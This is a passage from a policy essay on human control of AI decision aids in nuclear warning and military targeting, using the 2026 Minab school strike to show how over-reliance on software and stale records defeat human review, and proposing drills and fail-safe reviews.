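None of these promises is a treaty or includes a way to verify compliance. They also leave "critical" undefined. An officer who reads a program's threat score aloud to the president is arguably "in the loop", even if the officer doesn't know how the program calculated it.

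American law adds little. Congress's declaration in the fiscal 2025 defense act is a statement of policy and does not ban the use of AI for warning or advice. A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied federal money to any automated system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not become law, and it too covered launching, not what the president hears beforehand.

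The list does not appear to have grown as of December 2026. The United States tried to spread its own wording through a political declaration on military AI, but the sentence on nuclear weapons in the February 2023 version was missing from the version other states endorsed that November. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called last month for agreements that turn "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". A future US administration could also drop the 2022 commitment without asking Congress, since it is policy and not law.

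### Would a person catch the error?

These pledges rely on a human decision-maker to prevent a software mistake from starting a war. The person can do this only if they notice the mistake and act to stop it. That takes independent evidence, enough time, the competence to judge, and the authority and willingness to refuse.

The person deciding needs evidence independent of the program, because the program's test record cannot show whether it is right in a particular case. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) points out that a very accurate launch detector can still produce a rare false alarm, and its overall accuracy does not show which alarms are false. People are also bad at noticing what a summary omits. Kahneman called this "what you see is all there is", meaning that people build the best story they can from the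 information in front of them and treat the rest as if it did not exist.

Amoroso and colleagues also doubt that AI gives leaders more time. Faster processing gives them longer to think only if checking the output takes less time than the software saves, and an opaque program takes longer to check. If software saves three minutes of compiling reports but its result takes four minutes to verify, the leader loses a minute. This is a good objection to the claim that AI gives leaders more time, but a weaker one to using AI at all, since not every check has to happen during the alarm. Checking also matters legally, because lawyers have not settled whether an honest but mistaken belief that an attack is under way excuses a state that responds with force.

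A missile's flight time sets a fixed limit on how long a nuclear decision can take, but in a conventional campaign, commanders often create the time pressure themselves by expecting staff to keep up with the AI system. Commanders could remove that pressure with an order.

The premise people most often take for granted is that the human is competent, and it is sometimes false. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) notes that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles the launch better. Kahn argues that putting a human in the loop can create a false sense of security and even cause accidents. The example holds for catapults because the Navy has launched enough aircraft to know how well the computer performs. No such record exists for nuclear attacks, so the case for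 a human there rests more on the lack of evidence that the machine is accurate, and on the view that someone must answer for the decision, than on proven human accuracy.

Human control also requires the authority and willingness to override the software. Amoroso and colleagues describe a lopsided incentive in which an operator who wrongly overrides the software takes the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the software. They also cite an anonymous source in Israel's targeting staff, who said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. In such an office, hardly anyone will use the formal right to refuse, even if everyone has it.

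A person reliably stops an error only when all four conditions hold. If each held in 90 percent of crises, independently of the others, all four would hold in

0.9⁴ = 0.66, or about two-thirds of crises.

They probably aren't independent. If all four failed in the same crises, the figure would be 90 percent, but those would be the most rushed and frightening crises, when a human check matters most.

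### A president who sees only a summary

Suppose an alarm comes during a tense week. Software has merged the sensor data, ranked the intelligence reports and drafted half a page, which a general reads to the president. The draft omits a second satellite's weak reading because the program gave it a low score.

The president alone has the authority to decide, which satisfies every official pledge of human control. But the president's only evidence about the missiles is the software's summary, relayed by a general, and the president has neither the time nor the skill to check it. The president may still know something the software does not, such as that the other country's leader sounded calm on the phone an hour ago. Whether the president would hold fire on that basis is hard to predict, because doing so during a real attack would look unforgivable.

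So this president fully meets only the authority condition and meets the others partly or not at all. Greater personal ability would not fix that, because a president cannot ask about a satellite reading without knowing it exists.

The four conditions make more sense as a test of the whole chain than of any one person. A duty officer can have the raw data and the skill to read it, while the president has the authority to refuse. Together they can catch an error that neither could catch alone, but only if the officer's doubt reaches the president. One remedy, inferred from the four conditions, is to put someone on the call who has seen the raw readings but not the software's draft. Shanahan's proposed disclosure of AI use would also help, especially if it listed what the program left out. No public experiment has tested either idea in a nuclear setting.

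### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) puts the death toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren, while Iranian state media reported 182.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published its investigation. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Without the Pentagon's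 report, what follows relies on unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and the final report may correct it.

These accounts agree that the basic error was in American records, which still listed the building as part of a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, as it had once been. A July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) repeats press reports that an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the remark in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating that database.

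Databases had also flagged the intelligence on possible Iranian targets as badly out of date, according to sources in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the flags for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

The role of AI is in dispute, partly because people make three different claims about it.

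None of these accounts establishes that AI identified the school as a military target. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor that the compound had probably been on a target list people had built over decades. His sources, former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign, were partly describing how such lists usually work. The military did use AI that day in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence and helps plan strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a language model inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but does not show that the school was one of them.

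A second claim, that people relied on AI to do checking that it did not do, has better support. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed over-reliance on AI among several preventable failures. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter working from the same investigation, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and that it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

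This doesn't fit easily with CNN's account, in which warnings existed and commanders went ahead anyway. Both accounts could be true if the flags were in the databases but Maven did not pass them on, or if different people saw different screens. The public reporting doesn't settle it.

Some people think more AI would have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, could have revealed the school. The military seems to agree in part, since The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Cooper's command has tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence. That would help if the AI uses current sources, but an AI that relies on the same outdated record would only add another approval.

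Whichever account proves right, the case is evidence that a human decision is not enough. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports Cooper as saying that a human always makes the final decision about what to strike. If so, a human approved this strike. Each review apparently relied on the same record, so the reviewers had no independent evidence. This common-cause failure would have misled a careful officer as easily as a program. Competence was probably not the problem, because anyone who saw the 2018 satellite image Erfan describes could have recognized its painted walls, soccer pitch and playground markings.

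Commanders had little time, but they had some control over how much. The senators note that the administration spent weeks planning the war. Erfan, again citing Bloomberg, reports that the command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such official reviewed the site. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, or nearly 21 eight-hour days. Ten people could do it in just over two days. The command had the authority to stop the strike but, according to CNN, set the warnings aside.

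Minab is a poor guide to a ten-minute missile alarm, because the target was fixed, the decision was one of about a thousand, and no incoming weapon limited the time to decide. It is closer to the preparation of nuclear strike plans. Those plans also depend on records of what is at each target, and a president choosing among them cannot see that a record is years old. Whether nuclear planners keep better records is not public.

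### Checks that a reviewer could run

Each condition can become a check that a command could fail. In the table, "inferred" marks a check that follows from the evidence but that none of the works discussed here proposes in this form for nuclear command.

| Check | The command fails if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plant wrong advice among right advice in drills | Crews accept too much of the wrong advice or reject too much of the right | Tao recommends showing operators an aid's failures in training. Testing the whole chain is inferred |
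| Count overrides separately for right and wrong advice | Crews override no more often when the advice is wrong | Inferred |
| Run the process with the aid switched off | Crews cannot finish within the warning time | Inferred |
| Time the checking | Checking takes longer than the software saves | Inferred from the argument of Amoroso and colleagues |
| Plant a doubt with a junior analyst | It never reaches the person who decides | Inferred from Minab |
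| Record who saw what, and when | Reviewers cannot reconstruct what the leader knew | The Pentagon's 2026 solicitation asks for a record of data sources. Adding people and times is inferred |

An override rate alone is weak evidence of human control. Suppose two warning centers each run 1,000 drill cases in which the aid is wrong 20 times, and both override it 30 times. Crews at the first center reject 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 right ones. Crews at the second reject 2 wrong answers and 28 right ones. Both centers report an override rate of 3 percent, but only the first has much control over its software. An override can also be a mistake, as when people bypassed the date warnings at Minab.

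It also takes many planted errors to show that crews reliably catch them. If crews catch all 20, they could still miss up to 14 percent in the long run, by the same 95 percent rule that applies to repeated tests of a language model. Showing that they miss fewer than 5 percent takes 59 planted errors with none missed. The errors must also be rare, or crews will learn to expect them and check more carefully than usual. At one error in every 50 cases, 59 errors require 2,950 cases, which would take a crew more than five years at ten cases a week. Pooling results across crews is quicker, but it measures average performance and can hide a weak crew. The drills must run on separate equipment to avoid another false alarm like the one in November 1979.

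Switching the aid off is the simplest of these checks and may be the most revealing. A crew that cannot do the work without the software cannot in practice refuse its advice, because they would have no other basis for a decision. Commands that cut staff after buying the software could fail this test even if nobody decided to give up human control.

Accuracy scores don't show whether an analyst's doubts reach the decision-maker. To test this, a reviewer could give a junior analyst a sound reason to question a warning, then check whether the doubt gets through, how long it takes and how much of it remains in the summary. In another letter about the Minab case, the U.S. Senate (2026) asks the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target and what happens after they report them.

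This can show only whether a president who wanted to refuse would have had a reason to. It doesn't measure a president's willingness to refuse, because presidents seldom take part in drills.

### Fail-safe reviews

These checks fit best in a nuclear fail-safe review. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams (September 2026), defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. A launch caused by a faulty circuit would be accidental, while one ordered by a president because of a false alarm would be inadvertent. The United States held such a review in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in the defense act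 for fiscal 2022.

Williams wants every nuclear-armed country to hold new reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. She thinks AI could undermine all three assumptions. She also argues that it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on AI assessments to keep up.

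Her claim that AI's role in nuclear operations is already an "emerging reality" relies mostly on AI's use in conventional wars, and Scharre and Depp found that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses lower priority. A review would be worthwhile whether or not she is right. Its first task would be to list every program whose output can reach a nuclear decision, including those that an intelligence agency or a conventional command bought for something else, because the number of such programs is currently a guess.

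Periodic review is a problem for software because a supplier can change a model in an afternoon, while a warhead design may stay the same for decades. A review every ten years would mostly examine programs that the command no longer uses. By inference, the command would need to repeat the drills after each major update, which would be expensive.

### Checking behind secrecy

Most of this work has to stay secret. An enemy could use published override rates to estimate how readily a warning crew dismisses an alarm, and could use a list of the errors that crews miss to deceive them. But reviewers with clearances can still examine the real displays and report to a legislature in private, while the government publishes the date of the review, its scope and whether the command passed.

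The Minab strike shows how that can fail. By July, according to Cohen, the command had let only a handful of officers see its interviews with those involved, although the material might have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. The standard intelligence review of the strike had not begun because, an American official said, the independent investigation replaced it. Members of Congress had repeatedly asked for the report but had not received it. An inquiry is not meaningfully independent if the responsible command can withhold it, so a fail-safe review would need its own right to send findings to Congress, preferably by a fixed date.

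Verification between rivals is much harder. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a government would never let a rival read its warning software, because the code would reveal how to fool it. Even if it did, it could install different software after the inspectors left. Neither Washington nor Beijing can therefore confirm that the other is honoring the 2024 understanding.

Rival governments could still exchange some information safely. Each could state which tasks it will never give to AI, explain what it means by human control, and announce when it has completed a fail-safe review. Each could also agree to call the other when a software fault causes an unusual alert. A government could lie about any of this, except perhaps the alert, which the other side might have seen for itself. Amoroso and colleagues would like a multilateral treaty, or failing that, national doctrine and military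 manuals, to require human-centered design, clearly assigned responsibility and training against automation bias. Without inspection, such a treaty would still rely mainly on each government's own reviewers.

A country that discovers its own crews accept false warnings, and fixes the problem, is safer whether or not its rival does the same, whereas cutting its arsenal while a rival cheats may leave it worse off. It is still exposed to the rival's mistakes, so it has a reason to share its testing methods, though not its crews' scores, even with an enemy.
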